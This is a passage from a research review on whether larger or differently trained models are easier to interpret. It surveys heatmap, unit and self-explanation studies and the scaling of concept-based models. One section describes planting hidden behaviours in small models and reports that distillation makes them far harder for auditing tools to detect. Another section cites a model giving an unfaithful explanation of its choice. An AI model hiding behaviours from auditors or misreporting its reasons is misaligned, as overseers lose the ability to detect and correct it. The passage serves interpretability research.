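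They also followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs of training. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, then declined while accuracy kept improving. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout. The authors suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for things like colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. If so, the change was closer to a change in effective complexity than in size, though they did not measure effective complexity.

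### Does every network have the same chance level?

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues found a problem with the two-choice task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026). They repeated the task for two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit. Participants should then have scored 50%, which is chance level. They scored 60.0% on the ResNet-50 and 53.6% on the vision transformer, probably because the weakly activating examples helped them rule out one of the answers.

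In the original experiment, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 26.4 for the transformer, which reverses their order. Dividing each gain by the points available above the baseline instead gives 57.5% for the ResNet-50 (23 of 40) and 56.9% for the transformer (26.4 of 46.4), which makes them practically equal. Small differences between networks on this task are therefore not safe to interpret, and the program may have the same problem because it uses the same weakly activating examples.

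Colin and colleagues designed two other tasks. In one, participants study a feature and then click where they expect it to appear in a new photograph. A click scores 50 on a spot with average activation and 100 on the spot with the strongest activation. In the other, participants describe the feature in words. A program measures how well each description matches the images and how closely different people's descriptions agree.

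The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Ideally each direction stands for one concept, which avoids polysemantic units. The study compared six vision transformers and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

| Network | Training | Click score | Description match | Agreement between people |
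|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

The two networks trained on labels, ViT-S and ViT-B, give the most direct comparison of size. ViT-B has about four times as many parameters, and it did better on clicks and agreement, with nearly the same description match. This is evidence against the idea that larger networks are harder to interpret, but it comes from only one pair of networks. ViT-B's autoencoder also had 7,680 directions, compared with 3,840 for ViT-S, so the larger network had a finer set of features as well as more parameters.

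The last five networks are about the same size, yet their click scores differ by up to 15 points. How a network was trained apparently mattered more here than the difference between ViT-S and ViT-B. Accuracy did not predict the scores. Across the six networks, the scores had a correlation of 0.91 with how tightly a feature's activation is concentrated in one part of the image. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for a similar link among single units in 2023 and found no reliable one.

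Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score. Ranking the networks by how well people said they understood them would therefore have been misleading.

### Comparing heatmaps with human masks

Cedro and Chlebus tested whether attribution methods produce better heatmaps for larger networks. They used 11 models with 6.9 to 302.8 million parameters. Seven were ResNets and DenseNets trained from scratch. The other four had been pretrained on other images: a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16.

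Each model learned three yes/no tasks: detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays, telling two kinds of pet apart, and detecting a pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung). All three datasets come with masks marking the pixels that show the infection, the animal or the air. On average, the masks cover 18.1% of a COVID-19 image, 29.7% of a pet photograph and 1.4% of a pneumothorax image. Cedro and Chlebus trained every model with three random seeds, for a total of 99 training runs, and explained 200 test images from each run.

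Three of the five attribution methods use gradients at the pixels: Saliency, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP. GradientSHAP averages gradients between the image and random baselines. Grad-CAM highlights regions using the network's last layers. Feature Permutation swaps 16-by-16-pixel patches between images and records how much the model's performance changes.

They scored the heatmaps in two ways. Relevance Rank Accuracy takes as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the mask contains and reports the share that lie inside it. If the mask has 9,000 pixels and 2,700 of the top 9,000 are inside, the score is 0.3. Dual-Polarity Precision, their own measure, also uses negative attributions, which mark evidence against the answer:

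score = ½ × (share of positive attribution inside the mask + share of negative attribution outside it)

The table shows the first score, averaged over the five methods, for all models except the pretrained ResNet and DenseNet. A random ranking of the pixels would get a score equal to the share of the image that the mask covers.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | COVID-19 X-rays | Pets | Pneumothorax X-rays |
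|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.268 | 0.342 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.265 | 0.341 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.245 | 0.341 | 0.018 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.258 | 0.352 | 0.018 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.252 | 0.348 | 0.027 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 0.281 | 0.358 | 0.027 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.270 | 0.350 | 0.023 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 0.243 | 0.338 | 0.020 |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 | 0.240 | 0.322 | 0.020 |
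| Random ranking | – | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |

No family improves steadily with size. ResNet-101 is the best ResNet on pets but not on either kind of X-ray, and the middle-sized DenseNet, DenseNet-169, is best or ties for best in its family on all three tasks. ViT-L/16 has the lowest scores on two tasks, but it differs from the convolutional networks in framework and pretraining as well as size.

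Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 statistical tests of the effect of size, one for each combination of family, dataset, method and score. After correcting for the number of tests, 42 showed a significant difference. The largest model came first in 11 of these, and a smaller one matched or beat it in the other 31. Because there are more small models, the largest would come first in only about a quarter of the ResNet comparisons, a third of the DenseNet ones and half of the transformer ones if size made no difference. The actual total is slightly below what those shares would give, so the results are better evidence that larger models have no advantage than that smaller models have one.

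Most of the significant differences were also tiny. The 11 wins include three on the COVID-19 images, where ViT-L/16 beat ViT-B/16 on Dual-Polarity Precision with three methods. Its scores were 0.498 and 0.499, against 0.495 to 0.497 for the smaller model, and random attributions would score 0.5. The tests could detect such small gaps because each model had 600 heatmaps, but these came from only three trained copies, and copies of one model could differ more than the two models did. With Feature Permutation on the COVID-19 images, DenseNet-169 scored 0.377 on the first measure and DenseNet-121 scored 0.336. That gap of 0.041 is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds for DenseNet-121, which was 0.06.

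Dual-Polarity Precision barely separated any of the models when the heatmaps came from pixel-level gradients. It is also easy to misread for Grad-CAM, which gives only positive attributions, so the second half of the score is always zero. Spreading positive attribution evenly over a pet photograph would put 29.7% of the attribution inside the mask and score about 0.15. Grad-CAM scored between 0.155 and 0.225 on pets. Cedro and Chlebus describe these results as clearly above the baseline, but they put the baseline for positive-only methods at 0.

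Pretraining had no consistent effect either. Of 60 tests, 30 were significant, and the pretrained model did better in 15 of them. However, 14 of the 30 involved a pretrained DenseNet-121 that had failed to finish training properly on the dataset being tested. Of the other 16, 10 tested the ResNet-50 on COVID-19 images or pets, and pretraining helped in 8 of these. It helped in none of the 6 on pneumothorax images. The largest gain was in Grad-CAM's rank score for the ResNet-50 on pets, which rose from 0.373 to 0.458, more than any change in the size of a ResNet achieved on that dataset.

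### Why agreement with a mask is not faithfulness

A mask shows where people expect the evidence to be, so agreement with it measures plausibility more than faithfulness. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful heatmap would score near zero. An unfaithful heatmap can also score well. Pets are usually near the middle of a photo, so a method that always highlighted the centre would agree quite well with the masks without using the network at all.

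A low score can therefore mean either that the network relied on the wrong region or that the attribution method failed to show the right one. Cedro and Chlebus call agreement with the mask a proxy and note that useful medical evidence can lie outside the marked area.

The pneumothorax models classified images fairly well, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but their rank scores were close to zero. Cedro and Chlebus suggest the models may have relied on cues outside the marked regions, and also mention that the masks are very small. Mask size accounts for most of the gap in scores between datasets. The best pneumothorax score, 0.033, is more than twice the random level, and so is the best COVID-19 score, 0.377. The best score on pets, 0.458, is only about one and a half times the random level. The pneumothorax heatmaps locate the marked area poorly, but relative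 to chance they are no worse than the others.

Cedro and Chlebus also ran a check that is closer to faithfulness. They gave ten layers of a trained network new random weights and measured how much the heatmaps changed, from 0 (no change in the pattern) to 1 (no remaining correlation). A heatmap that stays the same cannot depend much on what those layers learned. Saliency heatmaps changed by 0.79 for ResNet-18 and 0.89 for ResNet-101. For ResNet-50, they changed by 0.85 without pretraining and almost 1 with it. The heatmaps of the larger and the pretrained ResNets thus seem to depend more on the learned weights, even though they did not reliably match the masks better. Dependence on the weights is a minimum requirement, since a heatmap can meet it and still mark the wrong pixels.

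*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* tests faithfulness without masks. It deletes one image patch at a time, records how far the network's score for the correct class falls, and checks whether the attribution method ranks the patches in the same order. The researchers first train the network a little further on images with missing patches so that such images are not unfamiliar, which hardly affects its accuracy. They report a trade-off between accuracy and the quality of explanations. They also report lower scores for a ResNet-50 with wider layers, which seems to conflict with the automated study of units, where wider layers scored better. Both findings can be true, because a network could have clearer units and still combine them in ways that heatmaps capture badly.

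### A small network for medical images

Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022) mainly study adversarial attacks in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, but they also link smaller networks to better heatmaps. They trained four ResNets with 8 to 50 layers and a plain network with five convolutional layers on chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions and scans of the retina. All five networks had similar accuracy on ordinary images. In one test on attacked chest X-rays, the plain network got 88% right, while the ResNet-50 got less than 1%.

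To find out why, they compared saliency maps from the two networks. The five-layer network's maps were concentrated on the regions relevant to the disease, while the ResNet-50's were scattered. The researchers judged a set of example images by eye, without masks or a numerical score. This evidence is much weaker than that from Cedro and Chlebus, who compared thousands of heatmaps and found no consistent advantage for small networks.

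"Smaller" here mainly means shallower, and a shallower network can have more parameters than a deeper one. The five-layer network has about 8.5 million weights because it uses large 7-by-7 filters and doubles their number at every layer. A standard ResNet-50 has roughly three times as many weights, but an eight-layer ResNet with smaller filters could easily have fewer than the five-layer network.

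Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to show that the ResNet-50 had learned a more complex function. They compressed the outputs of each network's last layers into two dimensions and drew the boundary between the classes. The ResNet-50's boundary looked more intricate, with more images close to it. They acknowledge that the compression loses information, so the drawing may not match the real boundary. The attacks are better evidence because they resemble the test behind the critical sample ratio of Arpit and colleagues. By that standard, the five-layer network had the lower effective complexity on the chest X-rays.

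When Rodriguez and colleagues retrained the ResNets on attacked images, the ResNet-50's saliency maps became more concentrated on the relevant regions than those of the 8-layer ResNet, reversing the earlier difference. The ResNet-50 had as many parameters as before, so its size alone cannot explain why its first heatmaps were scattered.

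## Studies of language models: size, training method and data

Researchers can compare self-explanations from many language models, including ones whose weights are private. Three recent studies tested whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully. All three changed the input and observed how the model's answer changed, but they measured faithfulness differently.

### Mentioning the words that matter

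In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from 13 families. The models answered questions about common sense and about whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then inserted a random adjective or adverb into the question and asked again.

In one example, a Qwen 2.5 model with 72 billion parameters read a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and had to judge whether the man is outdoors. It first answered that the text does not give enough information to tell. When "building" became "greyish building", the model switched to "yes" with a probability of 94%. Its new explanation did not mention "greyish", so the explanation was unfaithful by this test.

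The simplest score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention. A model can get a perfect score by repeating the whole question every time. The correlational test prevents this by also including words that had little or no effect. For each inserted word, it records whether the explanation mentions the word (1 or 0) and how far the word shifted the answer probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.94 for "greyish"). The score is the correlation between these two values, so a model whose mentions are unrelated to the words' effects should score about 0.

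A simpler version records only whether the answer changed. It accounts for 92% of the variance in the original scores and does not require the probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

Both versions of the test tend to give longer explanations lower scores. Very few inserted words change the answer (1.4% for the large Qwen model on one dataset), so most of the words a long explanation mentions had no effect. The table compares short and long explanations using the simpler version, assuming that 20 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer.

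| Explanations | Mentioned, of 20 words that mattered | Mentioned, of 980 that did not | Correlation | Correlation if half the words mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 (50%) | 98 (10%) | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Long | 18 (90%) | 490 (50%) | 0.11 | 0.44 |

In both rows, the explanations are 40 percentage points more likely to mention a word that mattered than one that didn't. The long explanations score lower only because words that mattered are rare. How rare they are depends mostly on how the researchers choose the insertions, but also on how easily the model's answer changes, so a model whose answers change less easily could score lower for that reason alone.

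Siegel and colleagues therefore designed another measure, F-AUROC. They prompt each model in five ways, from asking for a "very concise" explanation to a "very comprehensive" one, and plot the two percentages from each prompt as a point. F-AUROC is the area under the outer edge of these points. It runs from 0.5 to 1 and does not depend on how rare the important words are. In the example, a model scores 0.70 if it can give only the short or only the long explanations, and 0.78 if it can give both.

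Within each family, larger models had a higher F-AUROC. Scores on all the tests also rose with the models' accuracy. F-AUROC is designed to give higher scores to models that adjust their explanations when asked, so larger models may score higher because they follow such instructions better. This can't explain the whole trend, because the other tests don't score that ability.

Siegel and colleagues caution that they tested models only on ordinary common-sense tasks. An accurate model probably does these tasks using much the same evidence as a person would, so a plausible explanation is likely also faithful. The trend might not hold where training rewards a model for hiding how it decides.

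### Predicting a model's other answers

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. (Noah Siegel is an author of both studies.) For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second language model, the predictor, sees this answer and the description of another patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts what the first model will say about the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

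NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 80% to 84%, they remove a fifth of its errors, so the NSG is 20%. The similar questions come from real datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, because random word insertions can produce unnatural text.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, with five predictors. The explanations helped the predictors for every model, with NSG ranging from 11% to 37%. NSG rose steadily with size across six Qwen 3 models and tended to rise with size in the Gemma 3 family, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models. The researchers suggest that very weak models produce poor explanations of their own behavior, and that size matters little above a modest level of ability.

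They also counted explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

| Family | Smaller model | Misleading explanations (%) | Larger model | Misleading explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.6B | 15.1 | 32B | 7.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 1B | 12.9 | 27B | 6.2 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 8.4 | GPT-5.2 | 7.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | Haiku | 8.8 | Opus | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 | Flash | 5.8 | Pro | 7.8 |

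The rate roughly halves in the two open families. Among the proprietary models, it falls for Claude and rises for Gemini. Their developers do not publish parameter counts, so "larger" here means the more powerful product. GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 differ in version as well as size.

In one case, GPT-5.2 gave a misleading explanation for its choice between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and gave the principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

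This study also helps address the concern that larger models merely give more plausible explanations. Mayne and colleagues instead showed the predictors explanations from other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other model was stronger, so they seem to contain some information specific to that model, beyond good general reasons for the answer.

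### Changing a model's own answer

In the third study, the explanation is an edited version of the input. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ask a model to classify a text, such as a film review, as positive or negative. They then ask it to change the text as little as possible so that its own classification would flip, and have it classify the edited text. They measure faithfulness by the flip rate, the share of texts for which the classification changes. If a model classifies a review as negative, replaces "dull" with "engaging" and then classifies the new version as positive, the explanation counts as faithful.

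Kalyvas and colleagues tested four LLaMA 3 and six Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and pairs of sentences, using three kinds of prompt. In a regression that controls for the dataset, model family and prompt, each doubling of size is associated with an 11.9-point rise in the flip rate (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 14.7). The table compares this average with the overall change in each family. The table's rates are averages over the three prompts, and the last column is the total rise divided by the number of doublings.

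| Task | Family | Smallest model (%) | Largest model (%) | Points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LLaMA, 1B to 70B | 4.2 | 89.3 | 13.9 |
| Film reviews | Qwen, 1.5B to 72B | 12.4 | 87.3 | 13.4 |
| Sentence pairs | LLaMA, 1B to 70B | 19.8 | 88.5 | 11.2 |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen, 1.5B to 72B | 51.4 | 93.6 | 7.6 |

The gains are uneven. On film reviews, the LLaMA flip rate rises from 46% at 3 billion parameters to 90% at 8 billion, then stays at about 89% at 70 billion. Between the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the rate falls by an average of one point across the two tasks and three prompts. The figure of 11.9 points therefore summarises the range studied and can't be extrapolated, especially since a model that already flips 90% of its answers can gain at most 10 more points.

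Kalyvas and colleagues call this analysis descriptive, not causal. The models in a family can also differ in ways other than size. For instance, the two smaller LLaMA models are from version 3.2 and the two larger ones are from version 3.1.

The flip rate also depends partly on skills other than self-knowledge, such as understanding the request and editing the text competently. A poor classifier that calls every review negative would have a flip rate of zero however well it edited. A model can also raise its flip rate by rewriting reviews completely, which would reveal little about which words had mattered. The researchers checked for this and found that most edits stayed close to the original.

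Kalyvas and colleagues also measured how many of the edits fell on words that people had marked as evidence, which is closer to plausibility. Larger models did better on this too. A prompt that asked the model to list the important words before editing the text produced the edits that best matched the human evidence in 15 of 20 settings. They write that this prompt lowers faithfulness, but its average flip rate over the 20 settings is 63%, against 62% for the plain prompt. Only the prompt that kept the original classification in the conversation had a higher rate, at 65%.

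### Why the three results differ

The studies all found clear improvement as models grow from around one billion parameters to several billion or tens of billions, but they disagree about larger models. Flip rates level off above that range, and Mayne and colleagues see no clear trend among the proprietary models. Siegel and colleagues, whose F-AUROC results also include proprietary models (Claude, GPT and Gemini), report that larger models score higher in every family.

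Part of the reason may be that the tests require different things. Suppose a model gives a patient's age as the decisive factor in its diagnosis. If that is true, the explanation helps a predictor anticipate the model's diagnosis for an older or younger patient, so it raises NSG. It contributes nothing to the test of Siegel and colleagues if inserting the word "greyish" changed the answer. In the test of Kalyvas and colleagues, the model would have to choose a new age that changes its diagnosis, and it could fail to do so even if it had correctly identified age as decisive.

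A ceiling effect may explain why the flip rates level off, but it doesn't explain why NSG stops rising with model size, since the highest NSG was 37%. Mayne and colleagues also cite earlier work in which larger models had mixed results or did worse.

### A model built around labelled concepts

Self-explanations describe a model from the outside. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of size and data based on evidence from a model's internals. It is a technical report from Guide Labs, a company that develops language models designed to be interpretable.

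Their models have an added concept module just before the output layer. The module rebuilds the model's internal state as a sum of three pieces: known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. The known concepts are 33,732 topics, such as Mediterranean cuisine, that an automated system labelled in the training text. The model learns about 101,000 unknown concepts without labels, and the residual is whatever remains. Since the output layer only takes weighted sums, the score of every possible next word splits exactly into contributions from these pieces.

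The researchers measure four properties:

- Concept loss is the error in detecting the known concepts in new text. Lower is better.
- Independence loss measures how much the known and unknown pieces overlap. Lower is better.
- Concept contribution is the share of a word's score that comes from concepts instead of the residual. If the known concepts contribute 3, the unknown ones 2 and the residual 1, the share is 5/6, or 83%.
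- Concept alignment is a rating from 1 to 5 by another language model. It judges whether the words that a known concept promotes match the concept's name.

Concept contribution includes unknown concepts, so it can be high even when most of the score does not come from concepts people can name.

### Separating parameters from training tokens

Madsen and colleagues trained two families of these models. One writes from left to right, like most language models, and the other is a diffusion model that fills in masked words. They used four computing budgets per family, each with four to six model sizes. First, they fitted a formula that depends only on the amount of computation C:

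m(C) = e ± A·C^(−β)

Here m is one of the four measures and e is the value it approaches as C grows. The sign is plus for measures that fall towards e and minus for measures that rise towards it.

This formula cannot separate size from data. Computation is roughly 6PD, where P is the number of parameters (here excluding the embedding) and D the number of training tokens. One billion parameters with 20 billion tokens cost the same as two billion with 10 billion, so the formula predicts the same score for both. The second formula gives each factor its own term:

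m(P, D) = e ± (A_P·P^(−α) + A_D·D^(−β))

The exponents α and β determine how quickly the parameter and token terms shrink. For independence loss in the diffusion models, α is 0.904 and β is 0.659, so doubling the parameters cuts the parameter term by 47% and doubling the tokens cuts the token term by 37%. Which factor matters more also depends on the sizes of the two terms. For concept loss in the same models, the token exponent is larger (1.255 against 0.427), yet parameters matter more over the range studied, presumably because the token term is already small there.

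The table shows R², the share of the variation between models that each formula accounts for.

| Measure | Left-to-right models, C only | Left-to-right models, P and D | Diffusion models, C only | Diffusion models, P and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Independence loss | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Concept contribution | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Concept alignment | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.93 |

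The improvement suggests that models with equal budgets differ systematically. Concept loss and independence loss improve mainly with parameters, alignment improves mainly with tokens, and concept contribution is in between. So no single way of dividing a budget between parameters and tokens is best for all four measures. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a post about these results, suggests that a larger model has more room to encode concepts and that more data clarifies what each concept means.

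The second formula has five adjustable numbers instead of three, so it should fit the data better. Predicting results for a model outside the fitted data is a stricter test. The table compares predictions from small diffusion models with the results for Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters and 1.35 trillion training tokens.

| Measure | Predicted from C | Predicted from P and D | Actual |
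|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The formula with separate terms predicts concept contribution slightly more accurately than the formula based on computation alone, but it predicts independence loss and alignment less accurately. Guide Labs reports that independence loss turned out better than predicted. That is true of the prediction from computation alone, but the result was much worse than the formula with separate terms predicted. Although the formula with separate terms fit the small models better, its predictions were not better overall.

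These are also long extrapolations. The fits use budgets from 10^19 to 3.09 × 10^20 operations, a 31-fold range, although Madsen and colleagues describe the study as covering three orders of magnitude of computation. Steerling-8B used about 250 times the largest of these budgets.

### What the formula leaves out

The training procedure changed some of Steerling-8B's scores while its size stayed the same. Its independence loss was 1.91 after the main training run, 1.55 after a further stage with a revised objective, and 2.86 after training to follow instructions. The last value is worse than either formula predicted. During the main run, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined, and independence loss rose sharply in the final third, even though the model kept seeing more tokens. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise in independence loss to two schedules, one that masked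 more and more of the text and one that made the model rely increasingly on its own concept predictions instead of the correct labels.

Small models may also score badly because they use the same concept list as much larger ones. The smallest has an internal state of 320 numbers in which to represent about 135,000 concepts, and its concept module contains about 89% of its parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B. Larger models could therefore score better partly because the list is smaller relative to their size, and a shorter list might produce different exponents.

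The most important limitation is that the models were trained to do well on most of these measures. The training objective includes concept loss and independence loss, and another term pushes the residual towards zero, which raises concept contribution. Larger models usually reach lower training losses, so it is not very surprising that these measures improve with size. Alignment is more informative because nothing in the objective rewards it directly.

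These results do not show that ordinary language models become easier to interpret as they grow, because such models have no concept module and most of the measures cannot be applied to them. The results therefore do not conflict with Nanda's remark that tiny transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the results, but its web summary of the same title as the report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), calls Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model".

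The researchers also did not test whether people understand the larger models better, but they did test whether concepts were useful for controlling the model. After the main training run, strengthening a concept inside Steerling-8B made it appear more often than asking for it in the prompt did, but the text was much less fluent. Strengthening some concepts had no effect, however strongly it was done. A later stage that trained the model to respond to such changes improved both results without adding any parameters.

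### The same behaviour with different training

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) kept model size nearly constant and varied the training. They trained small language models to show unusual behaviours and tested how easily interpretability tools could find those behaviours. Researchers often evaluate interpretability tools on such models because they already know what the tools should find.

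The study has 61 models, built from OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 versions with about one billion parameters each. There are three behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in military conversations. The researchers planted them with three training objectives:

- imitating conversations that show the behaviour
- learning from documents, such as news articles, that imply it
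- learning to prefer answers that show it over answers that don't

The researchers applied each objective with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. A seventh method added the behaviour to OLMo's original preference training data, which is closer to how a model might acquire an unwanted behaviour naturally.

A behaviour could be easier to find simply because it appears more often. The researchers therefore adjusted the learning rate and amount of data until the behaviour appeared about equally often across versions on relevant prompts. In almost all versions, its frequency was within 6 percentage points of that produced by the seventh method. They also excluded one group of submarine models because the behaviour was too easy to guess from ordinary outputs.

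The researchers used four tools to search for the planted behaviours. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Steering adds the average difference between the altered and original models' activations to the altered model's activations as it writes, which can exaggerate the planted behaviour. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activations into likely words. For the activation oracle and steering, another language model that did not know the behaviour had to identify it from the results.

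The scores varied widely between training methods even though the behaviours were equally strong. The seventh method had the lowest or second-lowest scores with the oracle and steering for every behaviour, but no ranking of the methods held for all behaviours and tools. With the logit lens, for example, the seventh method did not make the preference for Italian food especially hard to find.

The largest effect came from distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a teacher model that already has the behaviour. The oracle identified the behaviour in 41.1% of cases for the originally trained models, 16.3% for the distilled ones, and 5.6% for distilled models whose teacher had learned from preferences. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data are stylistically unnatural and leave traces the tools can detect, whereas a teacher's outputs look more like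 ordinary text.

The training data also affected how hard the behaviour was to find, but not always as expected. Adding unrelated data made it clearly harder to find in two of eight comparisons with the oracle, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Replacing the submarine training data with new synthetic data made the behaviour harder to find at the same strength. The order of the training examples had little effect, although the researchers checked this only for the cake behaviour, which the tools rarely found anyway.

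Two models matched on how often they mention submarines could still compute quite different functions, and nobody measured their effective complexity. The adjustments to the learning rate and amount of data also mean that the methods differed in more than their training objective.

How large the differences look also depends on the tool. The main tests compare an altered model with the original, which an auditor of a real model may not have. When the oracle examined the Italian-food models without comparing them with the original, its scores were about the same for every training method.

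## Why results are hard to compare across studies, and what a comparable study reports

The choice of tool is one of many choices that can change a study's conclusion about complexity and interpretability. Some of these choices can reverse the conclusion, and studies often differ in several at once.

### Different measures of complexity

In He and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, attribution methods had higher faithfulness scores on DenseNet121 than on ResNet18. DenseNet121 has fewer parameters but far more layers, so the more complex network appears harder to explain if complexity is measured by parameter count, and easier if it is measured by number of layers.

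A reviewer who combines several studies first has to convert their results to one measure. This is easy if the measure is the number of parameters or layers, which anyone can count from a published design. Converting to effective complexity is usually impossible unless the researchers release the trained networks.

### Different measures of interpretability

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, distinguish three properties that people often call interpretability. A model is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they accept it as an explanation. For example, a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered days is comprehensible but not justifiable.

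In one study, 390 people gave nearly 3,000 judgments about rules learned from data in four subject areas. They showed no preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas they preferred longer ones. Since a longer rule has more conditions to check, the same increase in complexity could lower comprehensibility and raise plausibility. The experiment measured only plausibility, and it used rules instead of neural networks.

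Measures of a single property can also disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of the three, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, measure how far the predicted probability falls when words are deleted. For sufficiency, only the words in the explanation are kept, so a smaller fall is better. For comprehensiveness, those words are deleted, so a larger fall is better.

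Suppose a model classifies the film review "great, never dull" as positive with a probability of 0.9. This number and the others in the table are invented.

| Explanation | Probability with only this word | Probability without this word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| "never" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

"Great" is the more faithful explanation by sufficiency because it is enough for the answer by itself. "Never" is more faithful by comprehensiveness because removing it leaves "dull" behind, which weakens the answer more than removing "great" does. If explanations of small models tended to resemble "great" and those of large models "never", the apparent effect of size would depend on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure is never neutral and that evaluators have to justify it by how they intend to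 use the explanation.

Cedro and Chlebus scored the same saliency maps with two metrics, and on the COVID-19 images each metric favored a different model. ViT-B/16 scored higher on Relevance Rank Accuracy (0.293 against 0.278), while the larger ViT-L/16 scored very slightly higher on Dual-Polarity Precision. Both differences were statistically significant, so a paper that used only one metric could have reported a significant result for or against the larger model, depending on the metric.

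Using several measures helps less if they are alike. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a large comparison of attribution methods and ways to evaluate them, found that measures with similar procedures tend to produce similar rankings. Agreement among three deletion tests therefore supports a ranking less than agreement between a deletion test and a measure with a quite different procedure.

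### The same measure on different models

Studies of model size have a further problem because they compare scores from different models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show in *Normalized AOPC* that even perfect explanations can score differently on two models. Their version of comprehensiveness deletes features one at a time, starting with the most important, and averages the drop in the model's output over all the steps.

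Two linear models receive the same input, in which all four features equal 1. The first model has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4. Deleting its features one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, for an average of 0.75. The second model has weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, for an average of 0.90. The first model scores lower only because it relies on more features. If larger networks use more of their input, this measure will make their explanations look less faithful even when the explanations are correct.

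Edin and colleagues propose finding the lowest and highest scores that any ordering of the features could get on a given model and input, then rescaling the actual score to that range. Both linear models then score 1. They tried this on twelve language models with eight attribution methods. In nine of ten comparisons, rescaling changed the ranking of the models more than the ranking of the methods. On a dataset of news articles, for example, the rank correlation between raw and rescaled comprehensiveness was 0.90 for methods but only 0.25 for models.

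Raw deletion scores are therefore reasonable for choosing an attribution method for one model, but unsafe for comparing models, even two that differ only in their random seed. Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that had made such comparisons. With BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, the search for the limits took about a minute on one graphics processor for a text with 100 features and about ten minutes for one with 512 tokens.

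### Factors that change together

Confounding occurs when the factor under study changes along with something else that affects the result. This table uses invented numbers to show how confounding can reverse a trend.

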